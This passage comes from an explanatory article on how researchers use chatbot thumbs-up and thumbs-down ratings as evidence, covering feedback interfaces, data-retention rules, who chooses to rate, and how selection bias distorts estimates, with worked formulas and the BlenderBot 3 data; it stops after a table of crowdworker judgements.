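# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as evidence about chatbot behaviour, and their selection biases

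## What a thumbs rating records and why researchers use it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, which users can click to rate it as good or bad. The companies collect these ratings to find faults and to train later models. Researchers, some of them at the same companies, also use the rated conversations as evidence about how chatbots behave with real people. However, users rate only a small share of replies, and the people who click are not a random sample, so a figure calculated from rated conversations may not hold for the rest.

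### From the click to the stored conversation

A thumbs rating applies to a single reply. In Gemini, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a signed-in user clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" below the reply and may then pick a reason (such as "Offensive / Unsafe"), write a comment and include files uploaded earlier. People with school accounts and some work accounts get only the buttons. In ChatGPT, the thumbs-down button is also used to report conversations. OpenAI directs users to tap it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". ChatGPT's thumbs-down ratings therefore include both mild dissatisfaction with a dull answer and reports of possible lawbreaking, and a researcher who has the clicks but not the menu choices cannot separate them.

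The layout has changed little since the early days of ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, documented the May 2023 version. Clicking either thumb opened a text window with checkboxes modelled on "helpful, honest, and harmless", a common formula for what developers want from an assistant. Users who asked for a second reply could also rate it as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that this interface encourages quick, individual feedback about performance and discourages discussion among users. If they are right, thumbs data will contain more complaints about wrong answers than wider social concerns. However, they base their argument on the interface and a survey of users, not on a count of the feedback users sent.

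A thumbs rating sends the company more than the rated reply. When a user rates a reply in Claude, Anthropic stores "the entire related conversation", according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*, along with any custom styles and preferences. It excludes raw content from connectors (links to outside services such as Google Drive) unless the user pasted it into the chat. Google collects more: the conversation, the uploads, and personal content that Gemini fetched from connected apps. OpenAI's Playground, a test page for developers, has the narrowest rule of the three, as OpenAI offers to collect the conversation only up to the rated reply.

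A user rates one reply, but the company stores the whole conversation, which can run to fifty replies. This can make the rating hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher labels the conversation as flattering and sees a thumbs-up. The user may have liked the flattery, or a recipe twenty replies earlier.

### The basic terms

Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, here a click on a thumb. Implicit feedback is satisfaction or dissatisfaction that a researcher infers from what the user writes or does next, such as asking the same question again. For *UXBench*, a benchmark built at Tencent from the logs of a Chinese assistant, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted negative signals of both kinds in 40,000 sessions and found 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones, 199 typed complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. The repeated questions are weaker evidence of dissatisfaction,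 since people repeat themselves for other reasons.

Papers do not use "explicit" and "implicit" consistently. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats feedback in a user's follow-up messages as implicit, while *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) tags a typed "good job" as explicit. By the definition just given, typed praise is implicit because a person or classifier has to interpret the text.

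General traffic means all the conversations on a service, and the rated sample means the conversations or replies that received at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If users hold a million conversations in a day and rate 10,000 of them, the rating rate is 1% of conversations.

A rating rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts turns, conversations or users. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Counting the same ratings by conversation more than triples the rate to 2%, or about 120 of some 6,300 conversations. The rate by user could be higher still, but no more than about a third, because the 120 conversations came from at most 120 of the 372 developers. The 65 dislikes at Tencent, 0.16% of sessions, cannot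 be compared with Google's 2% because the Tencent figure leaves out likes.

The positivity rate is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. It excludes unrated replies, so 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down give a rate of 80% whether the chatbot produced 200 replies or 200,000.

Selection bias occurs when the chance of being included in a sample depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If users rate 4% of conversations that contain a wrong answer and 2% of the others, conversations with wrong answers will be up to twice as common in the rated sample as among all conversations.

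### Why researchers want this data

Researchers use thumbs ratings mainly because the judgement comes from the person the reply was for. Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues argued in *Beyond Turing* (2019), before current chatbots existed, that an agent that opens with "How may I help you?" should close by asking the user "Have I helped you?" They compared two transcripts from a restaurant-finding system, in both of which the system took a request for Eritrean food to mean any kind of food. The paid tester said yes and moved on, while the real user objected, repeated the request and explained what Eritrean food is like. Paid testers earn their money by finishing the task, so they lose nothing if the answer is wrong.

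The second advantage of thumbs ratings is their low cost. Eskenazi and colleagues concede that real users are expensive to recruit, but a chatbot's users come of their own accord and the rating button is already there, so an extra rating costs the company almost nothing.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for the user's verdict. They gave 26 models 2,000 replies to classify, half of which users had reacted to well and half badly. Guessing would score 50%. The best model without special training, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 75.3% but identified only 61.5% of the replies users had reacted badly to. A model the team trained for the task scored 77.2%. Newer models may do better, but in mid-2026 an automated judge was still a poor substitute for asking users.

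Implicit feedback is the other obvious substitute for thumbs ratings, and researchers can use the ratings to check it. Nam and colleagues call in-flow ratings the ideal solution in theory, because each one arrives with its context, but so few developers clicked that the researchers used the tone of the developers' messages instead. Tone gave a signal in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times as many as thumbs did. The two measures agreed more often than expected by chance, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a message that was not neutral, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

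### How long companies keep rated conversations, and what an opt-out covers

Researchers can only study conversations that still exist, and companies often keep a conversation longer if the user has rated it. How much longer depends on the company and the user's settings. The retention periods below are for consumer accounts and come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

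| Company | Rated conversation | Unrated, user allows training | Unrated, user has switched training off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 years | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | No separate period given | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with some exceptions | The same |
| Google | Up to 3 years | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read it | 72 hours |

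The gap between how long rated and unrated chats are kept is widest at Google, where a rating can extend retention from three days to three years for a user who has switched off the "Keep activity" setting. At Anthropic, the gap matters mainly for users who refuse training or delete their chats. Anthropic's five-year retention period for feedback is fairly recent. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists it among the company's changes of autumn 2025.

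At all three companies, rating a conversation overrides the user's opt-out from training, at least for that conversation. Anthropic's clause, which the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas reproduces, reads "Even if you opt-out, we will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" where the user has reported the material, for example through the feedback buttons. The exception existed before the opt-out, in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* that otherwise ruled out training on chats. Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic kept the exception in August 2025, when it changed its default to allow training on chats unless the user objected.

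OpenAI has the same rule. If a user who has opted out of training rates a response up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. When a user gives feedback with "Keep activity" off, Google collects it together with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, which trained reviewers may read and Google may use to develop its models. Business accounts get more protection by default. Anthropic does not normally train on its commercial customers' data, though a rating can permit it to do so.

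The rated sample can therefore include people whose other conversations can't be used for training, but users who know the rule have a reason not to leave a rating.

Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with that user's other chats. This protects the user, but it may prevent a researcher from telling whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand people or from fifty, or from comparing a person's rated chats with their unrated ones. The number of stored conversations may also differ from the number of ratings. Anthropic says on its help page that it "will store" a rated conversation, but its privacy policy says only that it "may store" one, according to the September 2026 text preserved in ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation*.

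### Three uses that ask different things of the data

Finding examples of a behaviour is the least demanding use of ratings, because the rated sample only has to contain some cases. A sample that leans towards failures helps, because the researcher doesn't have to read thousands of uneventful chats to find them. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI sought such reports from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, when it ran a contest for feedback on possible harms with prizes of $500 in credits, and that it later used reports of false answers to train GPT-4 to give fewer of them.

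Hong and colleagues similarly built one part of their benchmark from 4,900 conversations in which the user had given a reply explicit negative feedback. They asked models for a new reply and had a scoring model judge it. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a good reply 57.1% of the time. Hong and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose, so the score describes only how models do on those cases, not how often Gemini disappoints its users overall.

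To estimate how common a behaviour is, a researcher needs either a rated sample in which the behaviour is as common as in general traffic, or knowledge of how the rating rate differs between conversations with and without the behaviour. Collecting more ratings from an unrepresentative group of users makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment potential, their term for the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They estimated how common it is from 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, not from ratings, and found severe forms in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

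Comparing kinds of conversation, or one period with another, falls somewhere in between. The comparison works if the rated sample misstates both levels by the same factor. For example, if the sample doubles the apparent share of flattering conversations in both spring and autumn, a rise from 2% to 4% in the sample reflects a rise from 1% to 2% in general traffic, and the conclusion that flattery doubled is right. If a different sort of user starts clicking over the summer, that conclusion fails, and researchers can't detect the problem from the two percentages alone.

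Sharma and colleagues used rated Claude conversations for comparisons of this sort, both over time and between conversations with and without disempowerment potential. They list a change in who gives feedback as one possible explanation for the trend they saw. Comparing positivity rates also requires that pleased users be about as ready to click, relative to displeased ones, in one kind of conversation as in the other. If people who are happy with relationship advice click more readily than people who are happy with a piece of code, relationship advice will get the better score even when both groups are equally satisfied. How far the data can be trusted for each of the three uses therefore depends on who rates and when.

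## Which users and conversations get rated

A reply gets a rating only if the user notices the buttons, forms an opinion of the reply, has a reason to share that opinion, accepts that the company will see the conversation, and clicks one of the buttons. Users drop out at each step for different reasons.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies. Users notice the buttons under 800 of them, form a clear opinion of 400, and have a reason to report that opinion for 40. They are willing to share the conversation in 30 of these cases and complete 20 ratings. Users therefore rate 2% of replies, but that figure doesn't show at which step the other 980 dropped out. A bias at any step affects which ratings are collected. If newcomers are half as likely as other users to notice the buttons and otherwise behave the same, they will leave half as many ratings per reply.

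### Noticing the buttons

Some users don't know that they can rate a reply. In their May 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 78 people who had never given feedback through the interface why they hadn't. The most common answer, from 27 (35%), was that they were unaware of the option, and another 7 did not know how to use it. Another 21 lacked time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one person was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing. ChatGPT was six months old at the time, so more users have probably noticed the buttons since.

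Newcomers seem especially likely to be missing from the ratings. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they correct chatbots. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like clothing recommendations and general facts. They tended to abandon a conversation that went wrong because they did not know they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". Five people is a very small sample, and the interviews dealt mainly with typed corrections, so they are only indirect evidence about thumbs ratings.

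The position of the buttons matters too. Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features for an October 2026 study at eBay, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. They then had 24 eBay employees evaluate a selection of the feedback tools, and tested their own prototype on 13 eBay users. All 13 noticed thumbs placed below the AI's output, but some missed thumbs laid over an image. Among existing products, the buttons were harder to find where the user had to hover over the reply, press and hold it, or open a menu. The 13 testers had an advantage over ordinary users, however, because the researchers had asked them to find a way to report a problem.

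### Forming a judgement

Users can't mark down an error they haven't spotted. Several of the experienced users Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they checked answers only lightly. One looked at the overall structure and called this "more of a gut check", and another pasted answers without much thought when short of time. An invented reference in a well-written answer may therefore get no rating, or even a thumbs-up.

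The same researchers ran a second study in which 20 people each did two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, a modified version with extra tools for giving feedback. They judged that 54% of ChatGPT's replies gave information without evidence the user could check. If that is typical, users often rate whether an answer looks right, because they have no easy way to check whether it is.

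FeedbackGPT let people highlight passages, attach comments and get help with wording a complaint. The share of feedback messages specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%, and the average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. Clarity did not improve significantly (78% against 85%), and 9 of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them. A thumbs rating takes much less effort than a written correction, so people who sense that a reply is wrong but can't explain why may still give one. The experiment cannot show whether better tools would lead silent users to start rating replies, because the researchers chose tasks that participants could only complete by giving feedback.

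### Having a reason to report it

A user who got what they wanted has little reason to do anything more. Those who do respond may be trying to help rather than complaining. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 152 people who had written comments to OpenAI why they sent their latest one, and scored their reasons, giving extra weight to each person's main one. Contributing to AI development came first with 159 points, ahead of commenting on their own use of ChatGPT (94), technical faults (74) and suggestions for new features (73). Social or ethical concerns scored 32. However, these people had taken the trouble to write, and users who only click a thumb may have other motives.

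Users have less reason to give feedback if they expect nothing to come of it. Some of the eBay testers doubted that product teams would read their feedback, and only 17 of the 152 comment writers in Cooper and Zafiroglu's study had heard back from OpenAI. Repeated failures by the chatbot can also discourage feedback. One person interviewed by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues stops giving it if the AI gets basic things wrong more than twice. Others restart the conversation, try a different chatbot or do the work themselves. Some of the worst conversations may go unrated because the user has already left.

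Researchers disagree about what mainly motivates users to rate. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users respond because something delighted them or, "far more often, because something broke". Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who analysed the rated Claude conversations, call the raters a self-selected group and suggest that both notably helpful and notably problematic exchanges may be over-represented. By contrast, *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* warns that its optional ratings may favour satisfied users. All three are plausible guesses about motives, and none is backed by a measurement of how users who left no rating felt.

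The share of replies that users rate varies greatly with the setting. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a trial of chatbots for rheumatology, users rated 2,671 of 6,291 replies (42.5%), and 92.9% of the ratings were likes. At Google, the developers whom Nam and colleagues studied rated 0.6% of turns. The likeliest explanation is that people taking part in an evaluation see rating as part of the task, whereas developers at work want to get on with their code.

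### Accepting that the company will see the conversation

Privacy is an obvious reason not to rate a response, since a rating can hand over the whole conversation, even one that the user had excluded from training. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for the content of emails. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

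The survey gives little support to the idea that people will rate a conversation about spreadsheets but not one about an illness. Each respondent judged 30 invented scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, with the topic, recipient, purpose and safeguards varied at random. The topic made no detectable difference, and people were about as uneasy over work chats as over health chats. Respondents found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented, if the data was anonymous or if personal details had been removed, but even the safeguards had small effects. Failing to tell people about the collection lowered acceptability by about 4 points out of 100, compared with asking them first.

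Tran and colleagues did not ask about thumbs ratings, so their evidence is only indirect. It suggests that privacy worries would remove cautious people from the rated sample more than they would remove particular topics.

Users also have to know about the sharing for it to deter them. Most of the products Frik and colleagues inspected did not indicate what would happen to a user's feedback. Where there was a privacy notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote. A notice at that point may stop people from adding a comment, but it comes too late to affect that click.

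When the researchers showed the eBay testers a switch for withholding their user ID, most said they weren't very concerned about being identified, and some preferred to be identified so that eBay could contact them. But they were thinking about shopping, and people who have told a chatbot about their debts or their marriage may be more cautious.

### Completing the click

A user may be willing to give a rating that the product does not accept. Frik and colleagues found products that invited both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on mobile, and others with no way to give feedback on mobile. In pooled ratings from such a product, phone users would seem less satisfied than desktop users, or would be missing, purely because of which buttons they had. Products almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail.

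Some forms had compulsory parts, which could deter users who would click a rating but don't want to explain it. ChatGPT users reported few such difficulties in 2023. Of the 442 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had given feedback and answered the question, 95% found giving it easy. That figure doesn't include anyone who tried to give feedback and gave up.

Users with the most serious complaints may avoid the thumbs altogether. In a study by Frik and colleagues, some testers who saw a scenario as potentially harmful or as a technical fault at first looked for a "report" option or customer support instead, especially if they thought the thumbs were just a vote. If a product has a separate route for reports, its thumbs data may therefore miss some complaints about dangerous answers, even if it contains plenty about dull ones. ChatGPT should miss fewer of these complaints because its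 thumbs-down menu is also a reporting form, provided users know this.

A company can get more ratings by asking for them, but this also changes the sample. In *From customer survey feedback to software improvements*, Bertram, Hollender and colleagues (2025) warn that automatic requests annoy people in the middle of their work and may provoke bad ratings out of anger at the interruption. Their warning is based on their experience at the business software company SAP, not on a measured result. If they are right, a chatbot's positivity rate could fall when it starts showing pop-up requests, even though its replies are as good as before.

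### A few people or a few moments

Selection of people, selection of moments, or both can bias a sample of rated replies. Selection of people means that some users rate often and most never do, while selection of moments means that the same user rates some replies but not others.

A small example shows how a few frequent raters can dominate a sample. Imagine 1,000 users who each hold 20 conversations in a month:

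| Group | Users | Conversations each user rates | Total ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rate | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate once | 90 | 1 | 90 | 45 |
| Rate everything | 10 | 20 | 200 | 180 |

The positivity rate is 225 out of 290, or 78%. Ten people, 1% of the users, supplied 69% of the ratings, and they rated much more favourably than the other raters, who split evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Averaging each rater's positivity rate, so that every rater counts equally, gives 54%.

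Now suppose that five of the ten enthusiasts leave the service. The next month's positivity rate drops seven points to 71% (135 out of 190), although the chatbot is the same and nobody has changed their mind. The usual margin of error does not reflect this risk, because it is calculated as if 290 separate people had given the 290 ratings.

Something similar appears in real data from the mental health study, in which 3,086 users attached descriptions such as "Insightful" or "Misunderstood me" to 19,883 sessions, an average of more than six each. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* reports the results by user and by session. Counted by user, "Insightful" was about four times as common as "Misunderstood me" (67.1% against 16.4%). Counted by session, it was nearly ten times as common (46.5% against 4.8%).

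The ratio changes because people who chose "Insightful" did so in 4.5 sessions on average, while those who chose "Misunderstood me" did so in fewer than two. Satisfied people may rate more of their sessions, or people who feel misunderstood may stop using the service. In either case, counting sessions gives more weight to satisfied users.

Few people give a rating every time they use a chatbot. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 400 people who had used ChatGPT's thumbs how often they did so. Only 6% said every time they used ChatGPT, 23% said most times, 25% about half the time, 35% sometimes and 12% rarely. These answers are probably too high, since they imply that more than half of the raters give feedback in at least half of their visits, while logs from working products show far lower rates. Even for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, whose users rated unusually often, only 19% of conversations contained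 a thumb, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). People may overestimate how often they click, and Cooper and Zafiroglu also specifically recruited people who had given feedback.

The kind of conversation can affect how likely users are to rate it. *Experience developing a pediatric medical chatbot in Singapore* describes a hospital service for parents that handled most enquiries automatically and passed a few to live chat. The service asked all users for feedback on a five-point scale at the end. Between 2022 and 2024, users responded after 6% to 7% of the sessions that the chatbot completed alone and 17% to 21% of those that went to live chat. The live sessions also scored higher, at 4.1 to 4.3 points compared with 3.3 to 3.4.

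In 2022, live chats made up 4% of all sessions but supplied 10% of the ratings. The average of all the year's ratings is 3.46, but weighting live chats and other sessions by their share of sessions lowers it to 3.41. The bias is tiny because live chats were rare. If they had been a third of all sessions, they would have supplied well over half of the ratings at the same response rates.

The way to improve a sample of ratings also depends on whether its bias comes from who rates or when they rate. Persuading a wider range of people to rate would reduce the influence of the ten enthusiasts in the example, but the sample would still overrepresent strong reactions if the new raters also clicked only when a reply amazed or infuriated them.

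### How raters differ from other users

The natural way to measure how users who rate differ from those who don't is to compare the two groups in a chatbot's logs. Searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web found no published comparison of this kind for a current chatbot, whether by age, language, subscription plan or amount of use. The companies have at least some of the data needed, such as who pays and how often each person visits.

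Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users in 2023 comes closest to showing which users rate responses. Frequent users, especially daily users, were more likely to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The association was weak (0.17 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one) but statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They found no significant link between giving ratings and age, gender, region or training in AI, and did not test language or subscription plan.

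These results may not apply to ChatGPT users in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu wanted to hear from people who had given feedback, so they advertised in forums for ChatGPT enthusiasts and screened the paid respondents for feedback experience. This recruitment is why 76% of the sample had used the thumbs, so that figure is not an estimate of ChatGPT's rating rate. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35 and only 12 people were 55 or over, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference between young and old.

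If frequent users do rate more, the rated sample may lean towards approval. *Mind the Style* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used chatbots more often gave their conversation a higher satisfaction score. Each step up in frequency of use was associated with 2.6 more points, while changing the chatbot's communication style made a difference of 6.8 points. Participants scored the conversation for researchers and did not choose whether to rate it, so the experiment is evidence about frequent users' opinions but not about how readily they rate. The case for a positive lean is weak because it combines two modest associations from different studies.

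Heavy users would leave more ratings even if they rated the same share of replies as everyone else. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial with 981 participants, average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28, with most people towards the lower end. If everyone rated one reply in a hundred, the heaviest user would leave roughly 28 times as many ratings as the lightest. This biases an estimate of how many people encounter a behaviour, but not of how common the behaviour is among conversations, because heavy users also have more conversations.

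### Silent customers at Samsung

Before the current chatbots existed, Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) tried to work out how customers who gave no rating would have rated their chats. Their paper, *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, analysed a year of chats between Samsung's customers and its human support staff, covering 166,843 sessions after very short chats were excluded. At the end of each session, the agent invited the customer to rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale, and customers did so in 16.2% of sessions. The ratings were mostly good. Of the customers who responded, 45% were very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied, and 79.7% chose average or better.

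To estimate the missing ratings, Park and colleagues trained a neural network on the 27,057 rated sessions. It used the sequence of messages and the length of the pauses between them to predict whether the customer would choose one of the two dissatisfied ratings. When they applied it to the unrated sessions, it classed 54.5% of the customers as dissatisfied. They concluded that the ratings greatly overstated satisfaction because unhappy customers tended to leave without answering.

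That inference is fragile, mainly because the model learned only from people who rated. It works for silent customers only if they feel the same way as raters who wrote the same things with the same pauses. But a customer who gets an answer and closes the window without saying thank you may be content, yet leave the same kind of abrupt transcript as an angry rater.

The way Park and colleagues trained the model also inflates its count of dissatisfied customers. Only 20.3% of the raters were dissatisfied, but the researchers balanced the training data so that half were. In tests on other rated sessions, the model correctly flagged 82.5% of the dissatisfied customers, and its reported scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the others. If the silent customers had been as happy as the raters, it would still have flagged about a third of them (0.203 × 0.825 + 0.797 × 0.2 =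 0.33).

The model flagged 54.5%, so this accounts for only part of the gap. Error would explain the whole gap only if the model misclassified nearly half of the satisfied silent customers instead of a fifth.

Park and colleagues checked the model on silent sessions, but the results don't rule out that possibility. Three people read 100 of the sessions and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. Agreement between their majority verdict and the model's had a kappa of 0.296, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the model flagged about half of the silent sessions, this corresponds to agreement on roughly 65 of the 100, compared with about 50 by chance. The model was right on 81% of rated sessions.

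The readers did not agree very well with one another either (0.508), and like the model, they were guessing customers' feelings from a transcript. Park and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 customers the readers considered dissatisfied, which would have been the most direct test of the 54.5%. They acknowledge that the predictions need further validation. Their study gives reason to suspect that silent customers were less satisfied than raters, but not to treat 45.5% as a measurement.

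They also report a difference between countries that does not depend on the model. Most customers were in the United States, but thousands contacted the service from other countries, including India, Canada and the United Kingdom. Only 1% to 3% of the customers in those countries answered the survey, yet their satisfaction scores were similar to those of US customers. A group can therefore be almost absent from the ratings without this being detectable from its scores.

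The Samsung result is a poor guide to whether chatbot ratings are too positive or too negative. Samsung's customers could rate only once, after the chat had ended and a human agent had thanked them, so anyone who left angry before then missed the survey. A chatbot has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply, so an angry user can click one before leaving.

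## Why problematic exchanges can be over-represented

How much a rated sample overstates a problem depends on how common the problem is in general traffic and how much more likely users are to rate exchanges that contain it than those that don't.

### The over-representation formula

Let p be the share of general traffic that is problematic. Let k, the rating-rate ratio, be how many times likelier users are to rate a problematic exchange than an unproblematic one. If users rate a fraction r of the unproblematic exchanges, they rate a fraction kr of the problematic ones. As a share of all traffic, problematic exchanges with a rating come to p × kr, and unproblematic exchanges with a rating come to (1 − p) × r. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the problematic share of the rated sample, and r cancels out:

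**Problematic share of the rated sample = kp / (kp + 1 − p)**

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are problematic. If users rate 1% of the ordinary exchanges and 10% of the problematic ones, the service receives 9,990 ratings of ordinary exchanges and 100 of problematic ones. Problematic exchanges then make up about 1% of the rated sample, although they are only 0.1% of traffic.

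The over-representation factor is the problematic share of the rated sample divided by the share in general traffic. In this example it is 9.9, almost the same as k. The two are close only when the problem is rare:

| Share of traffic (p) | Share of rated sample, k = 2 | Share of rated sample, k = 10 | Factor, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 1.8 |

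The factor shrinks because no sample can be more than 100% problematic. This also affects comparisons: with k at 10, a problem that doubles from 10% to 20% of traffic rises only from 53% to 71% of the rated sample. When a problem's share of traffic doubles, its share of the rated sample roughly doubles only if the problem is rare.

Because r cancels out, a company could persuade its users to rate twice as often and still overestimate the share of problematic exchanges by the same amount, as long as k stayed the same. The bias must eventually shrink as users rate more. If k is 10, users who rate 10% of the other exchanges are already rating every problematic one, so k has to fall if they rate more of the others. Rating rates for chatbots in everyday use are usually far below that point.

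The value of k also depends on whether the researcher counts replies or conversations. Suppose users rate 1% of replies regardless of quality, so k is 1 for replies. A conversation of 10 replies then has a 10% chance of containing at least one rating, and a conversation of 50 replies has a 39% chance. A problem that occurs only in the longer conversations would be about four times as likely to enter a sample of rated conversations as one that occurs only in the shorter ones, even if no user ever reacted to it. Some serious problems do occur in very long chats. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues describe a group of severely dependent users who consulted Claude over 40 to more than 300 exchanges.

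Real ratings are less evenly spread than this, which weakens the effect. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 rated 3.9% of its replies, and the average conversation had 12 replies. If the ratings had been scattered at random, 38% of conversations would have contained at least one. Only 19% did, because the ratings were clustered, with an average of about two and a half in each rated conversation.

### Ratings at both extremes

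Delighted users click as well, and the formula hides this because it lumps all unproblematic exchanges together. When there are more than two kinds of exchange, the over-representation factor for each kind is its own rating rate divided by the overall rating rate. Take 10,000 exchanges of three kinds:

| Kind of exchange | Exchanges | Rating rate | Ratings | Share of traffic | Share of rated sample |
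|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 10% | 27% |
| Ordinary | 8,500 | 1% | 85 | 85% | 46% |
| Very bad | 500 | 10% | 50 | 5% | 27% |

The overall rating rate is 1.85%. The rated sample over-represents very good exchanges by a factor of 2.7 (5 / 1.85) and very bad ones by a factor of 5.4 (10 / 1.85), and under-represents ordinary ones. Anyone reading only the rated sample would conclude that the chatbot is erratic and that it excels about as often as it fails badly, when it actually excels twice as often.

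Slightly annoying exchanges can be under-represented in such a sample even if users rate them more often than ordinary ones. If users rated them 1.5% of the time, for example, that would still be below the 1.85% average. Whether this happens depends as much on how often satisfied users leave ratings as on how often annoyed users do.

Online reviews show the same pattern. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that the reviews on most platforms were polarised. They confirmed that customers with extreme opinions are more likely to post a review, using experiments and surveys as well as the review data. A platform's polarisation depends partly on how selective its customers are about which products they review.

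It is less certain why people with extreme opinions post more. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, say the usual explanations are that extreme reviews are more rewarding to write or that people post them at a higher base rate. They compare these with a third possibility, that potential reviewers drop out at different rates. If people with middling experiences lose interest sooner, mostly those with extreme experiences will be left to write reviews. Dropping out over days or weeks should matter less for a chatbot, where the rating buttons appear as soon as the reply does, so findings about reviews may not apply to thumbs ratings.

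*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It covers an assistant on Amazon's Alexa that guided people through recipes and home repairs and asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Users rated more than 5,000 conversations, 16.7% of the total, and their scores clustered at 1 and 5. The paper interprets this as a sign that people mostly give feedback after strongly positive or negative experiences. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it, because nobody knows how users would have rated the other 83%. An assistant that either finds the recipe or doesn't might get mostly 1s and 5s even if everyone answered.

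### A worked case: BlenderBot 3

Measuring k requires someone to judge the quality of unrated replies as well as rated ones. Meta published such judgements for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. BlenderBot was much weaker than current chatbots, so its error rate is only of historical interest, but its data still allow a full calculation.

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported in *BlenderBot 3* that the chatbot's first users, who came through a small advertising campaign, liked 4.0% of replies from the largest version of the model and disliked 3.0%. After the public launch the combined rate fell to 3.9%, still more than six times the rate that Nam and colleagues found among developers at Google (0.6% of turns). One likely reason is that BlenderBot displayed a permanent banner warning users of the model's flaws and mentioning that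 their feedback could help improve it.

The launch data appear in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, the 2023 paper on BlenderBot's successor, BlenderBot 3x. Meta's researchers sampled replies from the first three and a half months and paid three crowdworkers per reply to judge it good or bad, using the majority judgment. A reply counted as bad if it was inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or repetitive, or if it ignored the user's last message.

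| What the user did | Replies | Replies the crowdworkers judged | Judged bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 51,338 | 2,965 | 10.3% |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 26,747 | 1,515 | 46.8% |
| Disliked it as off topic | 21,584 | 1,495 | 61.6% |
| Disliked it for another reason | 5,195 | 1,390 | 29.5% |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 2,272 | 2,272 | 54.2% |
| Gave no rating | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 17.5% |

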